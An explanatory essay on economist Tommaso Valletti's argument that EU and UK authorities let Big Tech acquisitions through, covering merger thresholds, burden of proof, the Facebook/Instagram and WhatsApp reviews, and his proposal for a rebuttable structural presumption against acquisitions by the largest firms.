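# Tommaso Valletti's critique of weak merger enforcement against Big Tech

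## Who Valletti is and how mergers are reviewed in the EU and the UK

Tommaso Valletti is an Italian economist and a professor at Imperial College London. He was chief competition economist of the European Commission, the EU's executive body and competition authority, from September 2016 to August 2019, according to Imperial College London's *About Tommaso Valletti*. ProMarket's author page *Tommaso Valletti* lists large mergers whose economic analysis he led there, including Bayer's purchase of Monsanto, Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn and the attempted merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom. He has since argued that authorities in the EU and the UK let the largest technology firms buy hundreds of companies with little or no review, and that such buyers should have to prove that a deal is beneficial. In an essay for ProMarket, he also argued that economic consultants, whom merging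 firms hire to make their case, have contributed little of value to competition policy in twenty years.

Valletti's argument concerns merger control, in which a public authority reviews mergers and acquisitions and can clear them, attach conditions or prohibit them. In the EU, the Commission reviews the largest deals and national authorities review smaller ones. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers.

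### From notification to decision

In the EU, the Commission normally reviews a merger only if the firms' turnover (their annual sales) meets a set threshold. The firms must then report the deal to the Commission and wait for its decision before completing it. The main threshold requires the firms to have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them to have an EU turnover above €250 million each. An alternative threshold uses lower figures but adds turnover conditions in at least three member states.

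The Commission then has 25 working days for a first phase, or 35 if the firms offer concessions. Most reviews end there. If the Commission has serious doubts about a deal, it opens an in-depth phase of 90 working days, which can be extended to 125. Among Valletti's cases, the Commission cleared Microsoft/LinkedIn in the first phase, on conditions. It cleared Bayer/Monsanto after an in-depth review, once Bayer had agreed to sell large parts of its seed and pesticide business, and it prohibited Siemens/Alstom.

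The UK also has two phases, but firms there have no general duty to notify. The CMA's *Mergers* (2025), its guidance on jurisdiction and procedure as of 19 December 2025, describes notification as voluntary. CMA staff look for unreported deals and can call them in for review, even after completion. The CMA generally has four months from the deal's completion, or from its becoming public, to decide whether to open an in-depth investigation. Firms that complete a deal without notifying the CMA risk having to undo it. Meta bought Giphy, a library of animated images, without notifying the CMA, which investigated and ordered Meta to sell it.

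Phase 1 in the UK lasts up to 40 working days, and the CMA aims to clear simple cases by day 25. If it finds a likely problem, the firms can offer remedies straight away to avoid phase 2, in which a group of independent experts from the CMA's panel makes the decision.

The EU and UK legal tests differ more in wording than in substance. The Commission must decide whether a deal would lead to a "significant impediment to effective competition", and the CMA whether it would lead to a "substantial lessening of competition". Under both, the main question is whether customers would face higher prices, worse products, less choice or less innovation than they would without the deal.

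Under the EU test, a merger can be harmful without a large increase in market share. In September 2026 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld the Commission's decision to block the travel site Booking from buying eTraveli, a Swedish flight agency. The Commission estimated Booking's share of the European market for online hotel agencies at 60 to 70%, and the two firms barely competed. Schrepel (2026), in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, reads the judgment to mean that a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point can be enough if it helps keep competition weak where it is already weak. The ruling could still be appealed when Schrepel wrote.

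### Who must prove what, and how convincingly

The burden of proof determines whether the authority or the merging firms must prove their case, and the standard of proof is how convincing that proof must be.

Suppose a search company wants to buy a small photo app, and the evidence indicates a 60% chance that the deal would harm competition. If the authority bears the burden of proof, it can block the deal under a "more likely than not" standard, but not under an 80% standard. Now suppose the app is a year old and nobody can say with any confidence what it would have become. Neither side can prove its case, so the deal goes ahead if the burden lies on the authority and fails if it lies on the buyer. This lack of evidence is common with young companies, which is why the burden matters so much to Valletti's argument.

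In the EU, the Commission bears the burden of proof when it wants to prohibit a deal or impose conditions. The standard of proof was in dispute for several years. In 2016 the Commission blocked CK Hutchison, the owner of the mobile network Three, from buying its British rival O2. The General Court annulled that decision in 2020 and required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of harm. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the ruling in 2023. It held that the Commission needs a "cogent and consistent body of evidence" that harm is more likely than not, as White & Case's *EU Court of Justice in CK Telecoms sides with the European Commission* explains. The Court reasoned that merger review requires forecasting, which cannot meet a very high standard of proof.

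The same standard applies when the Commission clears a deal, according to Macfarlanes' *The European Court of Justice's CK Telecoms judgment and merger control*, so in principle the Commission needs no more evidence to prohibit a deal than to clear it. But it must build the case for prohibition itself, and if it misses the deadline, the deal counts as cleared.

In the UK, the standard rises as a case advances. The CMA opens an investigation if it sees a reasonable chance that the deal will meet the test for phase 2. To send the deal to phase 2, it needs a reasonable belief, justified by facts, that there is a "realistic prospect" of a substantial lessening of competition. A realistic prospect can be well below 50%. The CMA may still decide not to send the deal to phase 2 if the market is too small to justify the effort, or if benefits to customers outweigh the harm. In phase 2, the panel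 group must find that a substantial lessening of competition is more than 50% likely. The UK and EU standards are therefore about the same at the decisive stage.

### Why turnover thresholds miss start-ups

This matters only if an authority examines the deal, and turnover is a poor guide to a young digital company's importance. Many start-ups give their product away while they collect users and look for revenue later, so their turnover may be close to zero when a large rival has most reason to buy them.

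A buyer's turnover alone, however large, cannot bring a deal above the EU thresholds. If a platform with €60 billion of turnover in the EU buys an app with 40 million European users and €3 million of turnover, their combined turnover easily passes €5 billion. But they need not notify the Commission, because only the platform has €250 million of turnover in the EU. Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 fell below the thresholds for the same reason, and the Commission reviewed it only because Facebook asked it to.

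Mariniello reports in *Reinforcing EU merger control against the risks of acquisitions by big tech*, written for the think tank Bruegel, that the online platforms now covered by the EU's Digital Markets Act have bought nearly 700 small companies worldwide since 2000. They notified 19 attempted acquisitions to the Commission, so fewer than 3% of the deals reached it through ordinary notification. In the other cases the target's turnover was too low to require notification. The comparison is imprecise because some of the targets may have had little to do with Europe, and it leaves out reviews by national authorities.

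One remedy is to base the threshold for review on the price of the deal instead of sales. Germany and Austria have such thresholds, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral*. The EU does not, and the Commission has had to rely on referrals from member states.

### Referrals after Illumina/Grail

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to examine a deal below the EU thresholds if it affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory. In 2021 the Commission announced that it would accept such requests even from states that had no power to review the deal under their own law. This would have let the Commission review almost any acquisition of a start-up.

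The test case was Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina is an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and Grail is an American developer of blood tests for cancer that had no sales in the EU. The Commission took the case on referral and prohibited the deal in 2022. On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should not have taken the case. According to Foo of Reuters, the judgment means that the Commission may not encourage or accept referrals from national authorities that lack the power to examine the deal themselves.

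The Commission withdrew its 2021 guidance and its decisions on Illumina and Grail. Seven national authorities also had to withdraw their requests concerning Microsoft and the start-up Inflection AI, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology.

But the judgment didn't stop member states from giving their own authorities the power to "call in" deals below the national thresholds. An authority with that power has jurisdiction over such deals and can arguably refer them to the Commission. The Commission began to encourage this, and the first case came within weeks.

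Nvidia, the leading designer of the chips that train and run AI models, had agreed to buy Run:ai for about $700 million. Run:ai makes software that distributes computing work among such chips. Its revenues were negligible, so the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor those of any member state. However, Italy's authority may call in a deal if it sees concrete risks to competition and either the deal meets only one of the two Italian turnover thresholds or the firms' combined worldwide turnover is at least €5 billion. It called in the deal and referred it to the European Commission. The Commission accepted the referral on 31 October 2024 and received Nvidia's notification on 15 November, according to a press release republished by EU Reporter.

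On 20 December the Commission cleared the deal without conditions. It considered Nvidia dominant in chips for data centres, but found that Nvidia had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its chips work badly with competing software. Run:ai had no significant position in its market, and customers had alternatives, according to Data Center Dynamics' *European Commission approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai*.

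Nvidia sued anyway. According to the case summary on EUR-Lex, it objects to Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" and argues that the referral breached the Illumina judgment. The objection has some force, because a firm can check every threshold in Europe, meet none of them, and still face review in Brussels. Boyce (2026) reports in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* that judges at a March 2026 hearing asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts. The General Court had not ruled by mid-June.

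Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*, reported that by June 2026 nine EU countries had call-in powers and another twelve were due to get them. Geoffrey Gray of the Irish competition authority warned that if Nvidia won, several national authorities might have to review the same deal at different times. Gray also called the powers "pro-business", because countries have introduced them together with higher ordinary thresholds. Ireland raised its thresholds on 1 July 2026, and Gray expected this to remove about half of the roughly 100 deals it reviews each year. Apart from Italy, nearly every country with call-in powers had so far used them on just one merger.

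Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act helps authorities learn of deals they might call in. It requires gatekeepers, the large platforms designated by the Commission under the Act, to inform the Commission of any planned acquisition in the digital sector, whatever the target's turnover. The Commission passes the information to the member states, which can use it to request a referral. Mariniello points out that the Act provides for no further action. Since Illumina/Grail, a report under Article 14 can therefore lead to a Commission review only if the deal meets the EU thresholds or a member state has jurisdiction over it.

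### The UK's wider net

The UK has gone further by changing the thresholds themselves. Until the end of 2024 the CMA could review a deal if the target had a UK turnover above £70 million, or if the two firms together supplied at least 25% of some product or service, as Walker Morris' *What do the new UK merger control rules mean for your deals* sets out. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 revised both tests and added a third. Since 1 January 2025 a deal has needed to meet one of these:

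- **Turnover test:** the target has a UK turnover above £100 million.
- **Share of supply test:** the firms together supply or buy at least 25% of some product or service in the UK or a substantial part of it, the deal increases that share, and at least one of them has a UK turnover above £10 million.
- **Hybrid test:** one firm, in practice the buyer, has a share of at least 33% and a UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK.

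The share of supply test was already flexible. Any increase in share, however small, is enough, and the CMA can measure shares by things other than sales. When the drug company Roche bought the gene therapy firm Spark, the CMA counted employees and patents. But the test requires the two firms to overlap, and a start-up in a neighbouring market may not overlap with its buyer.

The hybrid test drops that requirement. Travers Smith's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* describes it as a tool against killer acquisitions, in which a firm buys a young rival to shut down its product. The target's link to the UK can be as slight as an office, a patent or an app that British consumers can use. The target need not have sold anything, so a start-up's lack of revenue no longer prevents the CMA from reviewing its purchase by a dominant platform.

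The CMA also takes a broad view of what counts as a merger. In September 2024, the same month as the Court of Justice's Illumina/Grail judgment, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had acquired a business consisting of Inflection's core team, the team's know-how and the accompanying licences. It cleared the deal in phase 1.

The 2024 Act also created a reporting duty for firms with "strategic market status", the UK's rough equivalent of gatekeepers. The CMA designated the first such firms, Google and Apple, in October 2025. Under the CMA's *Guidance on the mergers reporting requirements for SMS firms* (2024), a designated firm must report a deal in any sector if the target does business in the UK, the firm pays at least £25 million in total (including what it paid for earlier stakes), and its stake in the target reaches 15% or passes 25% or 50%.

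The report is about five pages long. The CMA takes up to five working days to check that it is complete, and the firm must then wait another five working days before closing the deal. If the CMA has not opened an investigation by then, the firm may close the deal, though the CMA can still open one within the usual four months.

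## Valletti's case: why harmful deals were let through

Valletti's complaint is mainly about the two decades before Italy's call-in power, the Digital Markets Act and the UK's hybrid test, which all date from 2022 or later. In ProMarket (2021), an online magazine on competition policy, he wrote that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft (GAFAM) had made 1,000 acquisitions in 20 years and that regulators worldwide had blocked none of them. In an interview with Shaxson in *The European System of Monopoly* the same year, he said that 97% of those deals "were not even assessed by anybody".

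### Counting the deals

Valletti gave no source for the 97%, and it is probably too high. Mariniello's count gives almost the same share for the Commission alone, but some deals that never reached the Commission did reach another authority. For example, the British and American authorities reviewed Facebook's purchase of Instagram.

In *The Future of Digital Mergers in a Post-DMA World*, the competition lawyer Viktoria Robertson looked at nearly 100 national merger cases in digital and technology markets. National authorities cleared 76% of them without conditions and prohibited 6%, which Robertson takes as a sign that they rarely challenge these mergers.

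But 6% is high compared with the Commission's record. Valletti counts about 30 prohibitions in the 8,000 cases the Commission had analysed since 1990, or less than 0.4%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the 8,000 cases come from every industry and Robertson's sample is not limited to Big Tech buyers.

A low prohibition rate is by itself weak evidence of lax enforcement, because most mergers are harmless, lawyers talk their clients out of hopeless ones, and authorities often accept conditions instead. Valletti describes a typical year at the Commission as having about 400 notifications, 30 in-depth reviews and 15 deals with remedies, and often no prohibitions. The absence of any prohibition among GAFAM's 1,000 purchases is harder to explain. These five firms already had very strong positions in search, social networking, online retail or software, so it would be surprising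 if none of the purchases had deserved a prohibition, though the count doesn't show how many did.

The count stayed at zero for another five months. In November 2021 the CMA decided that Facebook, by then renamed Meta, must sell Giphy, which it had bought in May 2020 for a reported $400 million, according to Olczak and Guest. One of the CMA's concerns was that Giphy might have become a rival in advertising. *Facebook GIPHY Summary of Final Report* (2021) notes that Giphy had earned revenue only in the United States, so the CMA could not use its turnover test and had to rely on the share of supply test. Meta appealed and lost on most points, and the CMA confirmed its decision in October 2022. The Commission had no jurisdiction over the deal, and Austria's Supreme Cartel Court cleared it with conditions.

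As of March 2023, Robertson counted only one successful challenge, against the Giphy deal, among more than 800 Big Tech acquisitions over about a decade. The following month the CMA blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, but it approved a restructured version in October. In January 2024 Amazon abandoned its purchase of the robot vacuum maker iRobot because it expected the Commission to block the deal. Valletti's figure of zero is therefore out of date, although authorities still stop very few of these deals.

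### What Valletti saw inside the Commission

Officials who review a merger depend on the merging firms for much of what they know about the market. Valletti told Shaxson that he and his colleagues had to become experts in agrochemistry for the agrochemical mergers, yet he "could never talk to a scientist", only to lawyers who had already filtered the information. In a case involving the chip designer Qualcomm, he met academic economists who had built a model for the company. Whenever he asked an economist whether a different assumption would change the result, a lawyer told the economist not to answer.

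The firms also had far more people. Valletti's team of 30 economists covered every major merger, antitrust and state aid case in Europe, while Google or Amazon could put hundreds of people on one case. By his figures, the CMA had 600 staff for a country of 60 million, or ten per million people. The Commission's competition department had fewer than 1,000 for half a billion, or fewer than two per million. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because its member states have their own competition authorities.

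Much of the firms' money goes to economic consultancies, of which Valletti names Compass Lexecon, Charles River Associates and RBB as the most important. He says their job is to create doubt. A consultant suggests that a merger could bring some efficiency, such as lower costs, and officials must then spend time dismissing a claim they expect to fail. The Commission's 2004 guidelines on horizontal mergers required the firms to demonstrate any efficiencies they relied on, so Valletti's complaint only makes sense as one about practice, where an official who leaves a plausible claim unanswered risks losing in court.

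The consultants' best opportunity is market definition, because market shares depend on it. If officials class Instagram as a photo app, Facebook is buying one of many small products in a market where it barely competes, but if they class it as a social network, the largest network is buying a fast-growing rival. Valletti says arguments over such boundaries left little time to consider harm.

He also says officials in the competition department fear being overruled in court. He told Shaxson that a reversed decision carries such a stigma there that it "freezes people from taking novel approaches". He thinks an authority that never loses in court is not ambitious enough.

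These pressures combined in the agrochemical mergers. In Dow/DuPont and Bayer/Monsanto, Valletti's team argued that a merger could reduce innovation as well as raise prices, because a firm has less reason to improve its products once it owns the rival whose customers it was trying to win. A law firm hired consultants and academics to attack the work, and critics at conferences accused the Commission of gazing into a crystal ball. The Commission still obtained larger divestitures than it otherwise would have. But according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Structural Presumption for Merger Review* (2023), Valletti believes the fight left "scars" on officials, who then returned to the usual analysis of price effects.

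This account comes from one insider who now campaigns to change the law. It is detailed and plausible, but Valletti doesn't name a harmful deal that the Commission cleared because consultants had worn its officials down. In the dispute he describes most fully, the Commission largely prevailed.

### Facebook/Instagram

Facebook agreed to buy Instagram in April 2012 for $1 billion, with $300 million in cash and the rest in about 23 million of its own shares. The share price then fell, and by August the deal was worth about $747 million, according to ITPro's *Facebook-Instagram merger gets US FTC approval*. That month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities, voted unanimously to close its investigation without action.

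In the UK, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which then handled first-phase reviews, also cleared the deal. It published its decision, OFT's *Facebook / Instagram Inc* (2012), on 14 August. Instagram had no revenue, so only the share of supply test could give the OFT jurisdiction.

The OFT found that, in the "supply of photo apps", several apps competed more closely with Instagram than Facebook's newly launched camera app did. It also thought Instagram was unlikely to become a rival to Facebook for advertisers in the short run. Two of its reasons, which Valletti cites in ProMarket, were that people did not look at Instagram for long and that the app collected little data about them.

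Valletti's later accounts are less precise. When he spoke to Shaxson, he called the market "Online Camera Apps" and included "commissioners" among the people debating it, though the European Commission had no part in the case. In 2023 he told The Capitol Forum that the reviewers asked about monetisation, did not know the answer and let the deal through.

The OFT asked the right question about advertising, but it judged Instagram's value to advertisers by how people used the app in 2012. Within a few years, Instagram was one of the world's largest advertising businesses. The narrow market definition probably made the deal look more harmless than it was, but it did not stop the OFT from considering advertising, so it explains less of this clearance than Valletti suggests.

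### Facebook/WhatsApp

WhatsApp cost Facebook far more, with the price rising from $19 billion at the announcement in February 2014 to $22 billion by completion, according to Fortune (2016). Facebook asked the Commission to review the deal because it would otherwise have had to report it in three member states, as Cleary Gottlieb (2017) explains.

The Commission cleared the deal in the first phase, without conditions, on 3 October 2014. It examined three kinds of service:

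- **Communication apps:** It found that WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger were not close competitors. Many people used both, and rivals included Line, Viber, iMessage and Telegram.
- **Social networks:** It found that the two firms were distant competitors, wherever one drew the boundaries of the market and whether or not WhatsApp counted as a social network.
- **Online advertising:** It found no problem even if Facebook put advertisements on WhatsApp or used WhatsApp data to target them elsewhere. Other firms would still sell targeted advertising, and plenty of useful data would remain outside Facebook's exclusive control.

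The main danger was network effects. A messaging app becomes more useful as more people join it, which can keep newcomers out. The Commission accepted that network effects existed but thought other features of the market weakened them. According to SCL's *Facebook Acquisition of WhatsApp Approved*, these were fast growth, short innovation cycles and market positions that were "often reshuffled".

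Valletti told The Capitol Forum that the reviewers treated WhatsApp as instant messaging, could not calculate its share of online advertising and approved the deal. His account leaves out most of the decision. The Commission considered advertising in some detail and did not settle the boundaries of the social networking market. Its conclusions depended on a forecast that enough rivals would remain.

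The Commission made that forecast without the data Facebook had on app use. In 2013 Facebook had bought Onavo, an Israeli company whose app recorded how much people used other apps on their phones. Valletti says that Onavo had been selling this data to the whole industry and that Facebook now kept it for itself. The data showed that WhatsApp was doing much better than Messenger, and staff reported this to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. The Commission would have found it harder to conclude that the two apps were not close competitors if it had seen that report.

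Valletti says the information "was available at the time", but he does not show that the Commission had it. The public learned of the Onavo data in December 2018, when a British parliamentary committee published internal Facebook documents. Valletti also says that Zuckerberg responded to the data by saying it was better to buy than to make. The FTC's 2020 complaint against Facebook quotes a similar line, "it is better to buy than compete", from a 2008 email, so that line cannot have been a response to Onavo's figures on WhatsApp.

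The €110 million fine is firmer evidence that the Commission lacked information. In 2014 Facebook told the Commission twice, in the notification form and in reply to a question, that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), matching was already technically possible in 2014, and Facebook staff knew it.

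Facebook replied that the errors were unintentional and had not affected the outcome. The Commission found the company "at least negligent" but agreed that the outcome was unaffected, because in 2014 it had also assessed the deal on the assumption that matching was possible. The clearance therefore stood. The fine was roughly half a percent of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp, too little to be much of a deterrent.

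### A failure of assessment

Authorities reviewed both Facebook deals, the two best-known examples of weak enforcement. Lower thresholds for review would have changed nothing, so these deals don't support lowering them. They show that authorities can review an important deal and misjudge it.

Both reviews also ended in the first phase. To continue, the OFT needed only a realistic prospect of harm and the Commission only serious doubts, but neither authority found even that. This fits poorly with an account that centres on the burden of proof, because the authorities saw too little danger to open an in-depth investigation and never had to decide whether they had enough evidence to defend a prohibition in court. Requiring Facebook to justify the purchases might still have helped, since Facebook held the Onavo data, but only if the authorities had been sceptical enough to test what it told them.

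Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, did get an in-depth review. The Commission cleared the deal in December 2020 after Google promised, among other things, not to use Europeans' Fitbit health data for advertising for ten years. Valletti asks why Google could not have developed the same technology itself and left Fitbit as a competitor.

He also distrusts promises about future conduct. When Ticketmaster merged with the concert promoter Live Nation in 2010, it agreed not to make access to Live Nation's events depend on using its ticketing service. By Valletti's account, it then claimed that the promise covered only Live Nation's events as a whole, and it avoided the condition for nine years. His other example is weaker. When Google bought the advertising firm DoubleClick, it said it would keep browsing records separate from users' names, and it dropped this policy in 2016.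 But the Commission had cleared that deal without conditions, so Google did not breach a remedy.

### Hindsight and the US ruling for Meta

Defenders of the authorities answer that the two Facebook deals look bad only in hindsight. In 2012 Instagram had about a dozen employees and no revenue. It became very large under Facebook's ownership, with the help of Facebook's engineers and advertising sales staff, and nobody can observe what it would have become alone. In *Technology Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, Manne, Bowman and Auer use the Instagram deal as a case study in their reply to calls for tougher merger rules.

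The objection is serious, but Facebook was remarkably good at spotting firms that would grow. An article in ProMarket cites a CMA finding that only Instagram, WhatsApp and Snapchat had won at least 5% of the time British users spent on social media in ten years. Facebook bought the first two and tried to buy the third. But Snapchat stayed independent and never came close to displacing Facebook, so an independent Instagram might not have either.

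The FTC sued in 2020 to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that Facebook had made them to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. On 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) describes the evidence that persuaded the court. When one of Meta's experts paid people to use Facebook or Instagram less, many of them switched to YouTube and TikTok. The same two apps gained most during an outage of Facebook and Instagram in October 2021. Once TikTok and YouTube were counted in the market, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

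This gives some support to Valletti's opponents. TikTok entered the US market in 2018, grew quickly and forced Meta to spend billions of dollars in response. Competition authorities have long relied on the prospect of such new rivals when they chose to clear doubtful deals. But TikTok arrived six years after the purchase of Instagram, and the court did not decide whether Meta's purchases had harmed anyone in the meantime. The law under which the FTC sued allows an injunction only against a current or imminent violation. It therefore did not matter "whether or not Meta enjoyed monopoly power in the past", in the words of Judge Boasberg quoted in Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025). According to Hogan Lovells, he acknowledged that personal social networking "may have been" a separate market in 2012 and 2014.

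The FTC gave notice of appeal in January 2026. According to Meta's brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still urging the appeals court to reinstate the case in October.

No rival comparable to TikTok has emerged in messaging. In a decision on whether rival AI assistants may operate on WhatsApp, the European Commission (2026) found that Meta had "at first sight" held a dominant position in consumer communication apps since at least January 2023. In 2014 the Commission had expected positions in that market to keep changing. WhatsApp might have become dominant without Facebook, so the finding is better evidence that the forecast was wrong than that the merger did harm.

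## Valletti's proposals: who must prove what, and which deals must be reported

Officials cleared Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp in the first phase because they saw little danger in either. Under Valletti's main proposal, the outcome would depend much less on whether officials see the danger. The law would presume that any acquisition by a buyer above a certain size was harmful, and the authority would block the deal unless the buyer proved it was beneficial. Economists call this a rebuttable structural presumption. It is structural because it is based on the size of the firm or the concentration of the market, and rebuttable because the firms may try to disprove it.

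As Cabral notes in *Mergers in High Tech* (2020), the Stigler report of 2019 had similarly proposed that tech giants should have to prove in court that their acquisitions were good for competition. Valletti's 2021 essay for ProMarket proposed a list of very large firms, revised every five years. He then developed the idea with Filippo Lancieri, a law professor at Georgetown University, most fully in *Towards an effective merger review policy* (2024), an article in the Oxford Review of Economic Policy. This version covers large firms in every industry.

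### The economic argument

Lancieri and Valletti start from a textbook model in which a few firms sell the same product. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. If firm 1 sells more, the price falls for firm 2 too. Firm 1 ignores firm 2's loss while the two are separate, but if they merge, the merged firm bears that loss. It therefore sells less than the two firms did before, and the price rises unless the merger also makes production cheaper.

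How much cheaper depends on the two market shares, s₁ and s₂, and on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. In the model, a firm's margin as a fraction of the price is its market share divided by ε. If shares stay the same, the merger adds 2 × s₁ × s₂ to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of all firms' squared market shares. The price falls only if the merged firm's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) drops below that of the more efficient firm, firm 1, by more than this fraction:

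s₂ / (ε − s₁)

Here are two invented mergers, with a price of €100 and an elasticity of 1.5:

| | Shares of 40% and 10% | Shares of 60% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in HHI | 800 points | 3,600 points |
| Firm 1's marginal cost | €73.33 | €60 |
| Firm 2's margin per unit | €6.67 | €20 |
| Merged firm's cost must fall below | €66.67 | €40 |
| Required cost cut | 9% | 33% |

In both columns, the cost must fall by more than firm 2's old margin. A good merger might achieve a 9% cut, but 33% would be hard for any merger to achieve. Savings on fixed costs, such as those from closing a duplicate head office, don't count because they don't change the cost of the next unit. This matters for software, where most of the cost is in writing the product.

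Valletti told The Capitol Forum that every merger between rivals is bad for consumers if it brings no efficiencies. The model supports this, but the harm can be tiny. If two firms with 2% of the market each merge, the HHI rises by 8 points and a cost cut of about 1.4% is enough to keep prices from rising. The argument therefore supports a presumption against large mergers between rivals much better than one against mergers in general.

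Another open question is whether the presumption should be based on the level of the HHI or on how much the merger increases it. The required cost cut depends on the merging firms' shares and is the same however many rivals they have. The economists Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston concluded in 2022 that the increase in the HHI is more informative for an authority than its level. Lancieri and Valletti prefer the level, arguing that a mistake harms consumers more in a concentrated market because the few remaining rivals replace less of the output that the merged firm withholds.

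### Free services and unrelated markets

The model fits the Big Tech deals badly. Instagram had no revenue when Facebook bought it, so its share of sales, s₂, was zero. In the model, the merger therefore adds nothing to the HHI and needs no cost saving to be harmless. The same is true when a platform buys a company in a market where the platform sells nothing.

The formula is also hard to apply to free services. If users pay nothing and serving one more of them costs almost nothing, a 33% cut in marginal cost is a fraction of a cent. An economist could measure shares by users or time spent, and treat extra advertisements or weaker privacy as a price increase. A merger between two close rivals would probably still make users worse off, but the formula would not give a usable number.

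Lancieri and Valletti focus mostly on mergers between rivals, but they would apply the presumption to all mergers. They argue that the boundaries between digital markets keep moving, and that economics gives no reason to assume that buying a supplier or a customer is usually efficient. Their most practical reason is that requiring the authority to prove first that two firms compete would restart the long arguments over market definition. They would, however, accept weaker evidence of benefits for the part of a deal that does not involve rivals.

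These are reasons for one rule for all deals, but they don't show that purchases outside the buyer's market usually do harm. Valletti also worries about political power, which a firm can gain by buying companies in any market. Lancieri and Valletti cite a study Valletti wrote with Bo Cowgill and Andrea Prat, which linked the average American merger to a lasting rise in lobbying spending of about $200,000 a year, or 33%. But large firms merging with others in similar industries accounted for most of the effect, so the study offers little evidence about deals such as a search company buying a thermostat maker.

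### Which firms the rule would cover

Currently, the authority examines each deal and works out its market shares. Lancieri and Valletti would settle most of this in advance. They write in their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *Why Rebuttable Structural Presumptions Improve Merger Review*, that the presumption would apply "to firms, not transactions".

A firm could qualify by its turnover, its market value or the share of the population it serves. Lancieri and Valletti don't set the figures but offer the EU's Digital Markets Act as a benchmark. The Act presumes a platform has a significant impact on the EU market if it has had at least €7.5 billion of turnover in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. To be presumed a gatekeeper, it must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and at least 10,000 business users in the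 EU in each of the last three years.

The presumption could also depend on the industry. Lancieri and Valletti suggest, as examples, applying it to firms with more than 30% of an industry, or whenever the four largest firms together hold more than 50%. The 50% figure comes from a study by Koltay, Lorincz and Valletti, which found more signs of market power in European industries above that level but did not propose it as a legal threshold. Read literally, the 50% test would also cover a merger between two firms with 3% each that wanted to challenge the leaders, so the rule would need an exemption for small firms.

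The authority would measure concentration using the standard industry categories that statistical offices use. A permanent unit of economists and industry specialists would keep the figures up to date and publish a list of the firms covered. The categories are cruder than a market defined for a particular deal, but they cost less to use and give lawyers less to argue about. In a 2023 article for ProMarket, Lancieri and Valletti conceded that the approach would be harder in digital markets but thought it could still work for core services such as general search, app stores and cloud computing.

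Once a firm was on the list, it would have to report and justify every acquisition, whatever the target's business. Valletti told The Capitol Forum that Amazon would very likely qualify, so the presumption would have covered its purchase of the supermarket chain Whole Foods. At present, gatekeepers in the EU and designated firms in the UK must report many of their deals, but the authority still has to prove harm to stop one.

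Valletti also thinks authorities should look more closely at the price of a deal. A buyer that pays far more than a start-up seems to be worth on its own may be paying to get rid of a competitor. One test he mentions compares the price with the target's net tangible assets, such as cash and equipment. Suppose a platform pays €1 billion for an app with €20 million of such assets. The remaining €980 million could reflect the value of weaker competition or, just as well, good software and a talented team. Almost every purchase of a software start-up would look suspicious on this test. Comparing the price with the market value of similar companies, which the 2023 article also suggests, is more informative if similar companies exist.

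### What the buyer would have to prove

The firms could overcome the presumption by proving three things:

- **They could not "make" instead of "buy".** The buyer must show that it could not achieve the same benefits through its own investment.
- **No less restrictive route exists.** If the buyer needs the target's patents, for example, it must show that it could not get a licence.
- **Consumers or suppliers clearly gain.** The gain could be lower prices, higher output, better wages or more innovation.

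The firms would also have to commit to delivering the promised benefits by a certain date. If they failed, the authority could order them to undo the merger. This would discourage firms from exaggerating those benefits, but it is difficult to separate two companies several years after they have combined their staff and software.

Valletti's slogan for the rule is "Make, don't buy." He says it doesn't punish success, because a large firm could still grow by developing products and entering new markets. Start-ups could still sell themselves to companies not on the list. He also cites Oliver Hart, who won the Nobel Prize for work on contracts. According to Valletti, Hart argued at a 2023 conference that firms can increasingly achieve by contract what once required a merger. If so, a merger mainly adds market power.

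Under Lancieri and Valletti's proposal, the evidence for these benefits would have to be more convincing when the buyer is larger, the market is more concentrated or the firms are closer rivals. A high purchase price or high profit margins would also raise the standard of proof.

It is unclear how often a buyer could meet this burden. In their 2023 article, Lancieri and Valletti argued that their rule would not block every merger it covered, because firms whose mergers had real benefits could prove them. But a month later, Valletti told The Capitol Forum that above a certain size he would make rebuttal "almost impossible". He equated this with "make, don't buy, period", which is close to a ban on acquisitions by the largest platforms.

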